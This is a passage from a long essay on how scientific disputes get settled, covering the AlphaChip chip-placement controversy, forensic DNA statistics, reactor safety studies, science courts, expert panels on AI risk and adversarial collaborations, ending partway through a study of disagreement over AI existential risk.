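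Harry Collins had described this kind of impasse in his 1985 book *Changing Order*, drawing on the early search for gravitational waves. When other physicists could not repeat Joseph Weber's claimed detections, Weber could answer that their detectors were not good enough. The test of a good detector was whether it detected the waves, but physicists could not apply that test without knowing whether there were waves to detect. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress.

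The poor layouts that Kahng's group got from Google's method could mean that the method was poor or that the group had run it badly. Anyone who already believed the method was superhuman could treat the layouts as evidence of a bad run. The critics, who believed annealing was better, could likewise treat its worse results in the Nature paper as evidence that Google had run annealing badly.

At least one of Google's objections was not circular, because anyone can check whether a group did pre-training without looking at the results. Still, the group could not repeat Google's pre-training, because Google had not released the 20 TPU blocks or any pre-training scripts. Goldie and colleagues answer that pre-training only means running the released code on several blocks. But an outsider who did that with other blocks would have got a different agent, and Google could have blamed a bad result on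 the choice of blocks. Google's instructions had also said that training from scratch gave results comparable to or better than those in the paper, so the group had some reason to think that leaving out pre-training was fair.

Other criticisms reused the group's runs, so they did not independently confirm its findings and were open to the same objection about the lack of pre-training. Communications of the ACM's *Updates Spark Uproar* reports a comparison by Patrick Madden, a computer scientist at Binghamton University, in which Google's method needed 35% more wire than RePlAce on average across 18 chips. It also quotes run times for one design from Igor Markov, who wrote *The False Dawn*. Google's method took 32.31 hours, annealing took 12.5 and a commercial tool took 0.05.

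### What Nature decided

On 20 September 2023 Nature added a note warning that the paper's performance claims were in question. The next day the journal withdrew Kahng's commentary because he had changed his assessment, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary*. Nature then reviewed the paper a second time. Goldie and colleagues quote an April 2024 email in which editor Karl Ziemelis told them that little needed correcting. In September 2024 the journal removed the note and published an addendum by the paper's authors.

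Goldie and colleagues describe this as a finding entirely in their favour. It is evidence that specialists who looked again saw no need for a correction, but only weak evidence about Chatterjee's allegation. Markov quotes Ziemelis saying, about an unrelated scandal, that allegations of misconduct fall outside peer review and are better left to the researchers' institution. Here the institution was Google, which was also the defendant in the lawsuit.

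The inquiry didn't settle whether Google's method was better than annealing or commercial software either. An editor can ask authors for more evidence but has no laboratory to produce it, and reviewers mostly judge what the authors send them. According to Markov, Kahng, as a reviewer in the first review, asked for results on a set of public test circuits, but the paper came out without them. Markov also says Nature accepted the paper on condition that Google release its code and data, but Google released the code seven months after publication and never released the TPU blocks. Moshe Vardi of Rice University, a former editor, told Communications of the ACM that he would not have published the paper. He asked, "where is the evidence?", but did not say the claim was wrong.

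Google's authors also objected that the 2023 paper by Kahng's group, an invited conference paper, had not been peer-reviewed. In response, the group wrote a new paper, which a specialist chip-design journal accepted in December 2025 after two rounds of review. Two peer-reviewed journals have now published papers that point to opposite conclusions.

### The 2025 retest

In August 2024, Google released an agent pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks, and it soon renamed the method AlphaChip. The release made possible a new study, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, in which Cheng, Kahng and colleagues went through Google's objections one at a time.

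| Google's objection to the 2023 study | What the retest did |
|---|---|
| No pre-training | Started from Google's own pre-trained agent |
| 26 programs gathering experience, against 512 | Used 256, citing Google's research that more would only add speed |
| 8 graphics processors, against 16 | Kept 8, the number that Google's researchers had recommended in 2022 |
| Stopped training too early | Doubled the training and repeated runs that failed |
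| Old manufacturing technologies | Added 7-nanometre designs, including Google's one public block |

The public block served as a check on the group's setup, much as physicists had tested gravitational wave detectors by giving them small electrical pushes of known size and seeing whether the detectors registered them. Google had published a proxy cost of 0.787 for the block, where lower is better. The group reached 0.772 without pre-training and 0.761 with Google's agent. Both results beat Google's, so it is hard to argue that the group ran the method badly. Annealing reached 0.750 on the same block.

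Annealing used less wire than pre-trained AlphaChip in seven of nine combinations of design and technology. AlphaChip had smaller total timing misses in five of the nine according to the paper's table, or six according to its text. On the larger designs, engineers beat AlphaChip overall in five of six cases. One of AlphaChip's worst results was on the BlackParrot design in 7-nanometre technology.

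| BlackParrot, 7 nm | Wire length | Power | Worst timing miss | Total timing misses | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 8.88 m | 1,569 mW | 201 ps | 1,449 ns | 58 hours |
| Simulated annealing | 7.27 m | 1,547 mW | 120 ps | 425 ns | 10 hours |
| RePlAce | 6.72 m | 1,540 mW | 96 ps | 590 ns | 12 minutes |
| Human engineer | 6.52 m | 1,536 mW | 89 ps | 357 ns | Under 12 hours |

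A commercial tool from Cadence, a design-software company, needed only 6.10 metres of wire. On the smaller Ariane processor, also at 7 nanometres, AlphaChip had lower total timing misses than annealing (105 nanoseconds against 141) but used 14% more wire.

The run times are somewhat unfair to Google. The group estimated that its computers ran the method about 2.6 times slower than Google's recommended set-up, and the group had also doubled the training. Adjusting for both would cut the 58 hours to about 11, which is close to annealing's time but still more than six hours. Annealing also needed no graphics processors.

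Google was right that pre-training matters. It cut AlphaChip's wire length on BlackParrot by 22%, and AlphaChip failed to learn at all without it on the largest version of Google's public block, which has 532 macros. But annealing still beat the pre-trained AlphaChip on that block, with 12% less wire and about a twentieth of the run time.

The group also found a likely reason why more training would not help much. It ranked 30 AlphaChip layouts by proxy cost and again by their final measurements. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.40 for wire length, 0.32 for power and only 0.09 for total timing misses. An agent that gets good at lowering the proxy cost may therefore do little for timing. Goldie and colleagues had replied to a similar finding in 2023 that weak correlations are normal in machine learning, since chatbots learn by guessing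 the next word. That is a fair defence of using a proxy, but it doesn't explain why annealing, given the same proxy, usually got a better score.

### Evidence that only Google can see

Google's strongest evidence comes from its own chips. Goldie and colleagues say that engineers used 10 AlphaChip layouts in one TPU, 15 in another and 25 in a third, and seven in a general-purpose processor. In May 2020, engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks without knowing which method had made them, and seven experts reviewed the rankings. Google's method ranked above one leading commercial tool on 13 blocks and below it on 4, with 3 ties. It ranked above another on 15 and below it on 1, with 4 ties. Goldie and colleagues say that software licences prevent them from publishing the full comparison.

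Markov suggests that Google may have used inferior layouts on unimportant blocks, as companies sometimes do with their own products. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd, because TPUs are a multi-billion-dollar project and it took them a long time to win the chip team's trust. They argue persuasively that the chip team would not knowingly have accepted bad layouts, but the team could have accepted good ones without knowing that a better annealing program would have matched them. The blind study is more relevant because it compared rival tools directly. However, outsiders can't check how well Google set up the commercial software, and Chatterjee's lawsuit alleges that Google misconfigured such tools in its comparisons.

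Both sides may be right about the chips they tested. Markov says TPU blocks leave more empty space than most commercial chips. An agent trained on TPU blocks should do best on similar ones. He also cites Google research in which pre-training improved layouts when the agent had trained on earlier versions of the same block. A company that revises its chips every year could benefit from that, though the benefit would be much narrower than the one the Nature paper described.

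Markov was working for Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, when he wrote the critique. Goldie and colleagues accuse him of hiding both this and his part in writing the Google manuscript that he cites as a separate evaluation. The April 2024 version of his critique states both facts. His best argument doesn't depend on trusting him, because readers can check that the six-hour claim leaves out 48 hours of pre-training. If one pre-trained agent served all five blocks, pre-training would add nearly ten hours to each. His claim that several separate teams reached the same conclusion is weaker than it sounds, since he belonged to one of them and Kahng, who led another, had supervised his doctorate.

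### What would have broken the circle

The pre-trained agent was the most useful thing Google disclosed, but it came out more than three years after the paper and seven months before Kahng's group submitted its new study. Releasing the agent in 2021, along with one public block and the score it should reach, would have prevented most of the argument about pre-training. Kahng's group could also have avoided trouble by agreeing the set-up in advance with the paper's two lead authors. Google engineers had answered the group's questions since April 2022, and had run the code on one of its designs and got similar results. But the lead authors left Google that summer, and they say the group never consulted them. A claim sheet should therefore name who can accept a test's conditions for each side.

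Google could also have avoided the regress without releasing any code, by running its method on public designs, with as much pre-training as it liked, and publishing the layouts. Anyone with a licence for the commercial software could then have measured their wire length, power and timing, and nobody would have needed to ask whether an outsider had run the method properly. This would not have settled the claims about speed, because a layout doesn't show how long it took to make. Communications of the ACM asked Google for benchmark results in 2024 and did not get them. Kahng's group was also slow to share. Goldie and colleagues say they asked more than ten times for the files needed to rerun its tests and did not get them. The group has since made its data public, and other researchers have reproduced its annealing results.

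A newer benchmark, ChiPBench, supplies some of what was missing. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) presented it at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in *Benchmarking End-to-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*. It takes layouts of 20 circuits through the rest of the design process and compares placement methods on the finished chip's power, performance and area. Wang and colleagues tested six AI placement methods and found the results unsatisfactory. The paper's 2024 preprint lists them at a Chinese university and at Huawei. Several of them had published a reinforcement learning method for the same task, so they had no obvious reason to make AI placement look bad.

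ChiPBench tests both sides' methods on the same circuits and replaces the proxy cost with measurements that chip designers care about. Some of the old objections could still arise. Unless developers submit their own layouts, they can blame a poor result on Wang's team giving their method too little pre-training or computing power. A public benchmark also can't include Google's private TPU blocks, so a poor score for AlphaChip would not contradict Google's claims about its own chips.

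## Expert panels and hearings: what past disputes show

Nature's editors could ask Google for more evidence about its chip layouts, but they could not make the two sides question each other, as courts and government panels can. Some of the best-documented examples are disputes about very small probabilities, such as the chance that two strangers share a DNA profile or that a reactor core melts. People had to act on these numbers before anyone could check them directly, and the same is now true of estimates of AI risk.

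### The Castro hearing

In February 1987 someone stabbed Vilma Ponce and her two-year-old daughter to death in the Bronx. Detectives noticed what looked like blood on the watch of a neighbour, Jose Castro, who said the blood was his own. A private laboratory, Lifecodes, compared the stain with Ponce's blood at three places on the DNA where people differ. It reported a match and estimated that about 1 in 100 million Hispanic people had the pattern, according to *DNA as Evidence* (1990), by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress.

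Lifecodes had cut the DNA into fragments and sorted them by length, which produced a pattern of bands on X-ray film. Two measurements of the same fragment never agree exactly, so a laboratory needs a rule for how close two bands must be to count as a match. It has to use the same rule when it estimates how rare the bands are. Suppose a laboratory declares matches with a loose rule that covers 6% of the bands in the population, but calculates rarity with a strict rule that covers only 2%. Each band then looks three times rarer than it should. With two bands at each of three places in the DNA, the laboratory exaggerates the rarity of the whole pattern by a factor of 3⁶ = 729.

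The judge later found that Lifecodes had used different rules for the two steps. *Representation and Re-Presentation in Litigation Science* describes early DNA experts who declared matches without saying why they had ignored an extra band.

Castro's lawyers, Peter Neufeld and Barry Scheck, took the films to a scientific meeting on forensic DNA in late 1988. There they spoke to Eric Lander, a geneticist and mathematician, and Richard Roberts, a molecular biologist who was a witness for the prosecution, according to the Banbury Center's *DNA Technology and Forensic Science* (2017). Scheck told Jane Gitschier, in *The Innocence Project at Twenty*, that Lifecodes had declared a match between two bands six standard deviations apart, a gap that measurement error alone would almost never produce. He said Roberts and others had assumed the laboratory's test would work because the same techniques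 worked in medicine and research.

The hearing on whether to admit the evidence lasted 12 weeks and filled 5,000 pages. After testifying, four of the experts, some from each side, met without the lawyers and wrote a two-page statement that the evidence was inadequate. The judge did not admit the statement as evidence, but the defence recalled two prosecution witnesses, who testified to its substance.

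In August 1989 Judge Gerald Sheindlin found that scientists accepted the theory that DNA could identify people, and that reliable techniques for doing so existed. But he also found that Lifecodes had not applied those techniques properly when it declared the match. Prosecutors could therefore use the tests to show that the blood was not Castro's, but not to show that it was Ponce's. Castro pleaded guilty later that year, so the case never went to trial.

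The hearing did well on all three criteria for settling a dispute. Experts from both sides agreed, the ruling came before the trial it was meant to inform, and later reviews upheld its distinction between a sound technique and a careless use of it. It helped that the experts had a narrow question and all examined the same films. The judge's three questions would also suit many AI disputes. People can agree that models can find software flaws and that good tests for this exist, but disagree about whether a particular company ran its test properly.

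### How the method changed the odds

The experts in the Castro case did not settle how to calculate the odds of a coincidental DNA match when the laboratory work is sound. *DNA Typing*, the statistics chapter of a 1992 National Academies report by a committee of scientists and lawyers, describes a Manhattan murder investigation in which the estimates ranged from 1 in 500 to 1 in 739 billion.

The low figure came from counting how many people in a database have the suspect's pattern. If nobody does, the analyst reports how common the pattern could still be. For example, if none of 100 people match, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that at most about 3% of the population, or 1 in 33, has it. This method needs few assumptions, but the size of the database limits how rare it can show a pattern to be.

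The high figure came from multiplying probabilities. At each place on the DNA, a person inherits one variant from each parent. If the two variants have frequencies p and q, the chance of having both is 2pq, because either parent could have supplied either one. The analyst then multiplies the results for all the places tested, which is valid only if the variants are independent. The committee showed how this can fail using traits that tend to occur together. If one European in ten has blond hair, one in ten has blue eyes and one in ten has fair skin, more than one in a thousand will have all three.

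Lewontin and Hartl argued in *Population genetics in forensic DNA typing* (*Science*, 1991) that ethnic groups within the broad racial categories tend to marry among themselves and differ genetically, so multiplying average frequencies could give seriously wrong answers. Ranajit Chakraborty and Kenneth Kidd, also population geneticists, replied in the same issue that the effect was too small to matter much.

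The 1992 committee tried to find a method that would be safe whichever side was right. Under its "ceiling principle", laboratories would sample 15 to 20 ethnic groups and use the highest frequency found in any of them or 5%, whichever was higher. The table shows the committee's example, with variants a and b at one place on the DNA and c and d at another. The last column assumes two more places have the same frequencies.

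| Frequencies from | a | b | c | d | Odds of a chance match, two places | Odds, four places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1% | 5% | 3% | 2% | 1 in 830,000 | 1 in 690 billion |
| Group 2 | 5% | 8% | 4% | 15% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 110 million |
| Group 3 | 11% | 10% | 4% | 7% | 1 in 8,100 | 1 in 66 million |
| Ceiling principle | 11% | 10% | 5% | 15% | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 9.2 million |

Counting would give 1 in 33 in both columns. The ceiling figure at four places is 75,000 times less impressive than the figure for group 1, although a juror might reasonably treat them the same.

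The committee had good reasons for this compromise. It thought forensic estimates should favour the defendant, and a laboratory could make up for the lost power by testing more places. But it had not decided whether the ethnic differences were large enough to matter, and instead assumed, "for the sake of discussion", that they might exist.

### Why the compromise prolonged the dispute

At the time, many American courts admitted a scientific method only if scientists generally accepted it. The National Research Council's *DNA Evidence in the Legal System* (1996) describes how judges treated the 1992 committee's remark about a "substantial controversy" as proof that scientists had not accepted the calculations. Some judges reasoned that the direction of scientific opinion did not matter as long as respected scientists still objected. Defence lawyers could therefore cite the 1992 report, which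 was intended to end the argument, to challenge the calculations.

The compromise also led to new disputes. Nobody had yet sampled the 15 to 20 groups, so the committee recommended an interim version using existing data and a floor of 10%. At four places, the smallest probability this rule allows is (2 × 0.1 × 0.1)⁴, or 1 in 6.25 million. But the committee's instructions were open to interpretation, and prosecutors and defendants presented very different numbers as the ceiling. The National Academies later calculated that if an analyst discarded one place and found only a single band at another, the limit rose 500-fold, to 1 in 12,500. Richard Lempert, who had served on the committee, was among those who criticised parts of its report.

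In October 1994 Lander, who had also served on the committee, wrote an article in *Nature* with his former opponent Bruce Budowle, an architect of the FBI's DNA programme. They declared that "the DNA fingerprinting wars are over", BioWorld (1994) reported. They argued that if the police had found a suspect by other means, it made no difference to a jury whether the odds were 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100 million. Their joint article is strong evidence that the two men agreed, but it did not bind anyone else, and *Forensic genetics through the lens of Lewontin* says the settlement did not satisfy Lewontin at all.

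The National Research Council's second report, *The Evaluation of Forensic DNA Evidence* (1996), used data from many populations, which the first committee had lacked. It compared the odds that different databases gave for the same patterns. Using a national database instead of a local one, or American frequencies instead of Danish ones, rarely changed the odds more than tenfold. The committee concluded that multiplying was accurate to within a factor of about ten either way, and that the ceiling principle was unnecessary. It also found that the 1992 committee had relied on a single study, by Lewontin, for its view that groups within a race differ more than races do. Larger studies had found the opposite.

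Analysts also checked the interim rule by comparing people within the databases. Among 58 million pairs from the same racial group, they found two possible matches at four places. They would have expected about nine if the rule's smallest probability had applied to everyone, so even that figure was cautious overall. Among American Indians, however, they found two matches in 1.7 million pairs, when the same probability would predict about 0.3. Two matches are limited evidence, but they suggest that Lewontin and Hartl's worry was justified for some populations.

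In *People v. Soto* (1999), a case about a rape committed in November 1989, the California Supreme Court accepted the simple multiplication method, saying that later scientific work had made the dispute obsolete. That answer has held up and most scientists accepted it, but it came too late for many of the trials that depended on it.

The dispute also focused on coincidental matches rather than laboratory error. The 1992 committee gave the example of a laboratory that reports odds of 1 in a million but has made one error in 500 tests. The chance of a false match would then be close to 1 in 500, even if the reported odds were 1 in a billion. The first committee wanted juries to hear the error rate. The second said that nobody could estimate it reliably and recommended saving part of each sample for an independent retest. This change of advice did not come from better data, and the panels did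 less to settle the question of laboratory error than any other part of the dispute.

### Reactor safety

Multiplying probabilities that might not be independent caused similar trouble in a study of nuclear power. In 1975 a team under Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published the Reactor Safety Study for the US government. Too few serious accidents had happened to estimate the risk directly, so the team calculated it from the chances of individual failures. For each possible starting event, such as a burst pipe, the team drew a branching diagram of which safety systems might then work or fail, and estimated the chance of each failure from records of pumps, valves and human mistakes.

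The team put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and thought this was accurate to within a factor of five. The report's executive summary compared 100 reactors with other dangers and showed them as about as likely as meteorites to kill 1,000 people. This comparison counted only deaths soon after an accident, not later deaths from cancer.

In 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the Reactor Safety Study. The group's seven members included Frank von Hippel, a physicist who had criticised the study, and Herbert Kouts, who had run the government's reactor safety research. They reported in 1978 that the study's branching diagrams were the best available method, and that the study had made thinking about reactor safety more rational. But they could not say whether its probabilities were too high or too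 low, and they believed it had greatly understated the uncertainty in them.

One reason was the study's treatment of failures that might share a cause. Suppose each of two valves fails once in 1,000 tries. If the failures are independent, both valves fail together once in a million tries, but if one fault always disables both, they fail together once in 1,000. When Rasmussen's team did not know which figure was closer to the truth, it sometimes multiplied the two and took the square root, which here gives about 1 in 32,000. The result is only a geometric midpoint, not an estimate of the true value, which could be 30 times higher or lower. The Lewis group objected to this shortcut.

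In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its support for the executive summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable. Two months later part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. After a routine fault, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's study had found that small leaks, routine faults and human error contributed much of the risk, and the Lewis group had complained that regulators were giving these too little attention.

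By then, American reactors had run for about 430 reactor-years over the previous decade. At 1 in 20,000 a year, the chance of a core melting in that time was about 2%. At the pessimistic end of Rasmussen's range, 1 in 4,000, it was about 10%. A single accident could not show that the estimate was wrong, but it supported the Lewis group's view that the range was too narrow. The accident also made regulators more interested in the method. Official inquiries called for its wider use, and it became a routine part of reactor regulation.

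The Lewis review was well accepted, with people from both sides signing the same report, and its conclusions have held up. But it should have come sooner. The Commission had been able to cite the 1975 numbers for three years, and the warning about small leaks came only six months before the accident. The review itself took about a year, a tenth as long as the DNA dispute, largely because it did not try to produce a better number. Rasmussen's probabilities lost their authority within four years, but engineers still use his method.

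### The science court

In *Science* in 1967, Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who ran an industrial research laboratory, proposed that governments use a permanent institution to rule on the scientific part of public controversies and leave the policy decisions to politicians. In 1976 a task force he chaired for a presidential advisory group described how this "science court" would work.

The sponsoring agency would choose a question of fact. Each side would appoint a case manager, and both would have to accept the judges, who would be skilled scientists from neighbouring fields with no stake in the answer. The case managers would then exchange lists of factual claims. Any claim the other side accepted would go straight into the record, and the managers would try to reword disputed claims until both could accept them. Only the remaining claims would go to a public hearing, where the managers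 would question each other's evidence. The judges would then publish what they thought was true and how certain they were, without recommending a policy.

Much of this resembles the Castro case, except that there the experts thought of narrowing the dispute themselves. The 1996 committee on DNA evidence suggested that judges could get a similar result by having each expert list the other side's statements they disputed, and why.

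The science court was hardly tried. In 1977 Minnesota's governor, Rudy Perpich, offered one to farmers fighting a high-voltage power line. The farmers wanted to argue about whether anyone needed the line and why it had to cross their land, as well as whether it was bad for their health. They did not agree to limit the hearing to health, and the court never sat.

The closest thing to a real trial was a board of inquiry on aspartame, an artificial sweetener. The US Food and Drug Administration approved aspartame in 1974 and suspended the approval the next year, after a neuroscientist and a consumer lawyer objected. Three scientists heard the evidence in early 1980, after a wait of more than four years, and reached a decision in less than a year. They rejected the claim that aspartame would cause brain damage, but wanted more animal tests for brain tumours before it went on sale. In 1981 a new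 head of the agency disagreed with them about the tumours, their main reason for delaying sale, and approved aspartame.

Critics of the science court also doubted that anyone could separate facts from values so cleanly. In her 1990 book *The Fifth Branch*, a study of scientists who advise American regulators, Sheila Jasanoff found that advisers and agencies negotiate the line between science and policy case by case, and that each gains from where it falls. Calling a judgment "science" makes it harder for outsiders to attack, while calling it "policy" lets the agency keep control of it.

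In Jasanoff's cases, advice often worked best when the two sides kept talking. For air pollution standards, for example, the Environmental Protection Agency sent drafts to a scientific committee, which returned them with criticisms until it was willing to say in a letter that they were an adequate basis for a decision. The agency chose the standard, but it found a standard much easier to defend once the committee had reviewed it.

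The ceiling principle shows what can happen when a panel does not clearly separate scientific judgments from policy choices. The 5% floor was partly a judgment about genetics and partly a decision to give defendants the benefit of the doubt. Courts treated the floor as a scientific finding, and scientists then attacked it as arbitrary. If the committee had published its best estimate and, separately, the margin it wanted to add for defendants, the geneticists could have argued about the estimate and the judges about the margin.

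### Panels on AI

Most panels on AI look more like the 1992 DNA committee than like a science court. They read the existing evidence and write a joint report, usually without calling witnesses from opposing sides. In March 2025 a committee of the US National Academies reported on AI and biological weapons at the request of the Defense Department. According to a summary by Lalitha Sundaram, a researcher at Cambridge, the committee found that AI tools could already help design molecules such as toxins, or would soon be able to. The tools could not modify a known pathogen to make it more harmful or design a new virus, and the committee knew of no datasets that could train a model to do either. It added that AI tools for biology do not necessarily make it easier to turn a computer design into a physical product.

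The claim about viruses needed narrowing within six months. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that AI models had written complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 worked. The models had been adapted to one family of small, very well-studied viruses, and their developers had excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from the original training data. The result contradicts the broad claim that AI could not design a working virus, but it does not show that the committee was wrong about human pathogens.

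The claim about physical work has held up better. The novice trial that Hong and colleagues ran that summer supports it, but only indirectly, because the trial tested general chatbots and the committee's statement was about specialised design tools. The committee's remark about missing datasets may prove the most useful, because officials can watch for those datasets. If someone publishes one, officials have a reason to look again without waiting for another committee.

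The International AI Safety Report has a broader scope. Governments commissioned it after a 2023 summit in Britain, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, and countries and international bodies nominated a panel to advise them. The report summarises research and does not recommend policies.

The International AI Safety Report deals with dissent mainly by describing it. For example, the 2026 edition says that some economists expect new work to make up for the jobs lost, while others think widespread automation could substantially reduce employment and wages. The 2025 edition did the same for the possibility that people lose control of AI, which some experts considered implausible and others likely. This is more honest than a compromise that nobody believes, and it avoids the 1992 committee's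 mistake of recommending a formula in place of an answer. But the passages usually don't say who holds each view, how many do, or what evidence would change their minds. Most readers already knew that experts disagree, and the report gives them little help with designing a test to settle the disagreement.

A Delphi study measures how much experts disagree. They answer anonymously, so that nobody defers to a famous colleague or has to defend a position in public, then read each other's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reports a three-round study of 272 experts, run in late 2025. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations continued their existing practices. The highest estimate was 21.5% (interval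 16.9% to 26.4%), for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

That interval describes uncertainty about the panel's average, and individual experts could be much further apart. Saeri and colleagues also say that the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. A "catastrophe" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. Two experts could both answer 10% while one was thinking of a pandemic and the other of a very expensive cyberattack.

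The chance of at least one catastrophe in five years depends on whether the risks are independent. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, it would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If they all described the same few disasters, it could be close to 21.5%, the figure for the highest-rated risk. Some of the categories clearly overlap, since an AI system that helped to make a weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The study's ranking of risks is therefore easier to use than its percentages. Even the ranking records only what experts thought, and more rounds would not produce new evidence.

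### Whether a year is too long

If developers replace their best models every four months and a panel spends a year on its report, the models that were new when the panel started are three generations old when it publishes. If officials rely on the report for another year, those models are six generations old by the end. The 2026 safety report described evidence on AI and hacking in February, and Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April.

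The DNA committees had more time, and they were also studying something that did not change. Human DNA was the same in 1996 as in 1989, so each new database added to what scientists already knew, and the second committee could correct the first. Better data ended the argument over match probabilities. A slow panel on AI may never get comparable data, because by the time the data could be collected, the panel will be looking at a different system.

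Shorter reports help panels keep up with subjects that change quickly. The safety report's organisers published two brief updates on such subjects in late 2025, between the annual editions. But a panel that hurries has less time to question witnesses or ask for data, and its ability to do so is its main advantage over a journal's reviewers.

It would make more sense for the panel to work on the parts of the problem that change slowly. It could spend its year deciding how to test laboratory uplift fairly, which baseline to use and what result would be worrying. An evaluator such as the UK AI Security Institute could then run the test on each new model in weeks, and the panel would meet briefly to hear objections, much as the air pollution advisers did with their drafts. Rasmussen's work suggests that this arrangement could last, since his method remained useful after people stopped trusting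 his numbers.

The panel would still have to revise its test occasionally, since the test could become saturated, as some hacking benchmarks already have. Laboratory trials take months, so a panel might have to accept a quicker substitute for some decisions and sometimes check it against a full trial. If the panel does state what current models can do, it can name the models and give a date after which nobody should rely on the statement.

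## Tests designed by opponents, blind contests and checkable answers

In the chip dispute, whenever one side ran a test, the other could blame the result on how the test was run. Opponents can make this objection harder to raise by designing the test together. Outsiders can also set the questions and keep the answers secret, as structural biologists do in a contest to predict protein shapes. Mathematicians often need neither arrangement, because other mathematicians or a computer program can check a proof.

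### Designing a test with an opponent

An adversarial collaboration is a study that people who disagree design together. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted it as an alternative to the usual exchange in journals, where one side publishes a critique, the other replies, and neither changes its mind. The opponents first find a disagreement small enough for a study to address and choose an arbiter they both trust. They agree on the method, and each side writes down in advance what it expects and what it would conclude if it turned out to be wrong. Ideally, the arbiter or another neutral person analyses the data, and everyone promises beforehand to publish the result, whatever it is.

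An early test designed by opponents came from a dispute over whether people work harder towards goals they have helped to set. Miriam Erez had found that they do, while Gary Latham had found that goals set by a boss worked just as well. With Edwin Locke as mediator, they compared their procedures, listed the differences and ran four experiments, which they published in 1988 as *Resolving Scientific Disputes by the Joint Design of Crucial Experiments by the Antagonists*. The most important difference was that Erez's experimenters had simply told people their goal, while Latham's had also given a reason for it. Assigned goals did about as well as shared ones when the experimenters gave a reason, so both sets of earlier results had been sound.

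Kahneman took part in a similar case. In 2010 he and the economist Angus Deaton reported that people's day-to-day happiness rose with income only up to about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth, who had used a phone app to ask people how they felt at random moments, reported in 2021 that it kept rising. The psychologist Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter while Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed Killingsworth's data together. *Income and Emotional Well-Being: A Conflict Resolved* (2023) reports that happiness levelled off at around $100,000, but only among roughly the least happy fifth of people. The 2010 survey had used yes-or-no questions to which most people gave the cheerful answer, so it could detect differences in unhappiness but hardly any in happiness. Kahneman and Deaton had found a real pattern in unhappiness but described it as a pattern in happiness.

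For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations about taking part. Most found the work harder than an ordinary study, mainly because they had to argue over the method before they had any data. Nobody rated the result as worse than their other research, and 27 would do it again. But only about a third said anyone had changed their beliefs, and nobody said the results had favoured the other side. The sample probably makes the method look better than it is, since everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a collaboration.

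The participants advised choosing opponents who are willing to learn something, writing the agreement down almost as a contract, and including junior researchers who have less invested in either theory. If a leading advocate refuses to take part, Isch and colleagues suggest recruiting someone who shares the advocate's view but has less to lose. That could help in AI disputes, where a company's chief scientist may have little reason to risk a public defeat.

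### Two theories of consciousness

The best-known recent collaboration shows that this is much harder when opponents disagree about a whole theory. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a system affect one another, and its supporters look for consciousness mainly at the back of the brain. Global workspace theory holds that something becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the front of the brain playing a large part. Leading supporters of both theories agreed on which predictions to test, and researchers who backed neither collected the data.

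*Adversarial Testing of Global Neuronal Workspace and Integrated Information Theories of Consciousness*, published in *Nature* in April 2025, reports the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at faces, objects and letters for different lengths of time. Integrated information theory had predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as a picture was on the screen, but the recordings did not show this. Global workspace theory had predicted a burst of activity at the front when the picture disappeared, and this was mostly missing. Each theory also got some predictions right.

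Neither side gave up its theory. The argument that followed was mostly about whether integrated information theory was science at all, which brain scans could not settle. The team had announced its first results in June 2023, and some press reports treated integrated information theory as the leading theory. In September, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling it pseudoscience. Its supporters objected, and the two camps were still arguing in *Nature Neuroscience* in March 2025, a month before the study came out.

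However, people can assess the letter's claim that the experiment tested predictions with little connection to the theory's core. The same problem can arise in any collaboration of this kind. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (2025), from a separate consciousness project called INTREPID, points out that the opponents need an experiment for which every theory has a prediction. A theory that doesn't directly cover the experiment can produce a prediction only with extra assumptions, so its supporters have little confidence in that prediction. If it fails, they can drop an assumption and keep the theory. The search for a test that suits everyone can also end in a compromise on something peripheral.

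Latham and Erez avoided this because they had no grand theories to protect. They had measured nearly the same thing and got different answers, so their procedures had to differ somewhere. Disputes over capability claims are often similar. For example, AISLE and Anthropic gave their models different amounts of help in finding the same flaws, and a joint study could have varied the amount of help.

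### Twenty-two people on AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tried the method on a much larger question. In a tournament it had run in 2022, AI experts gave a median 3% chance that AI would wipe out humanity by 2100. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, gave 0.38%. Months of discussion hardly changed either group's estimates, and some critics suspected the two groups had not listened to each other enough.

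Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) describe the follow-up in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. They recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the charity that paid for the project, had recommended many of the concerned group. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

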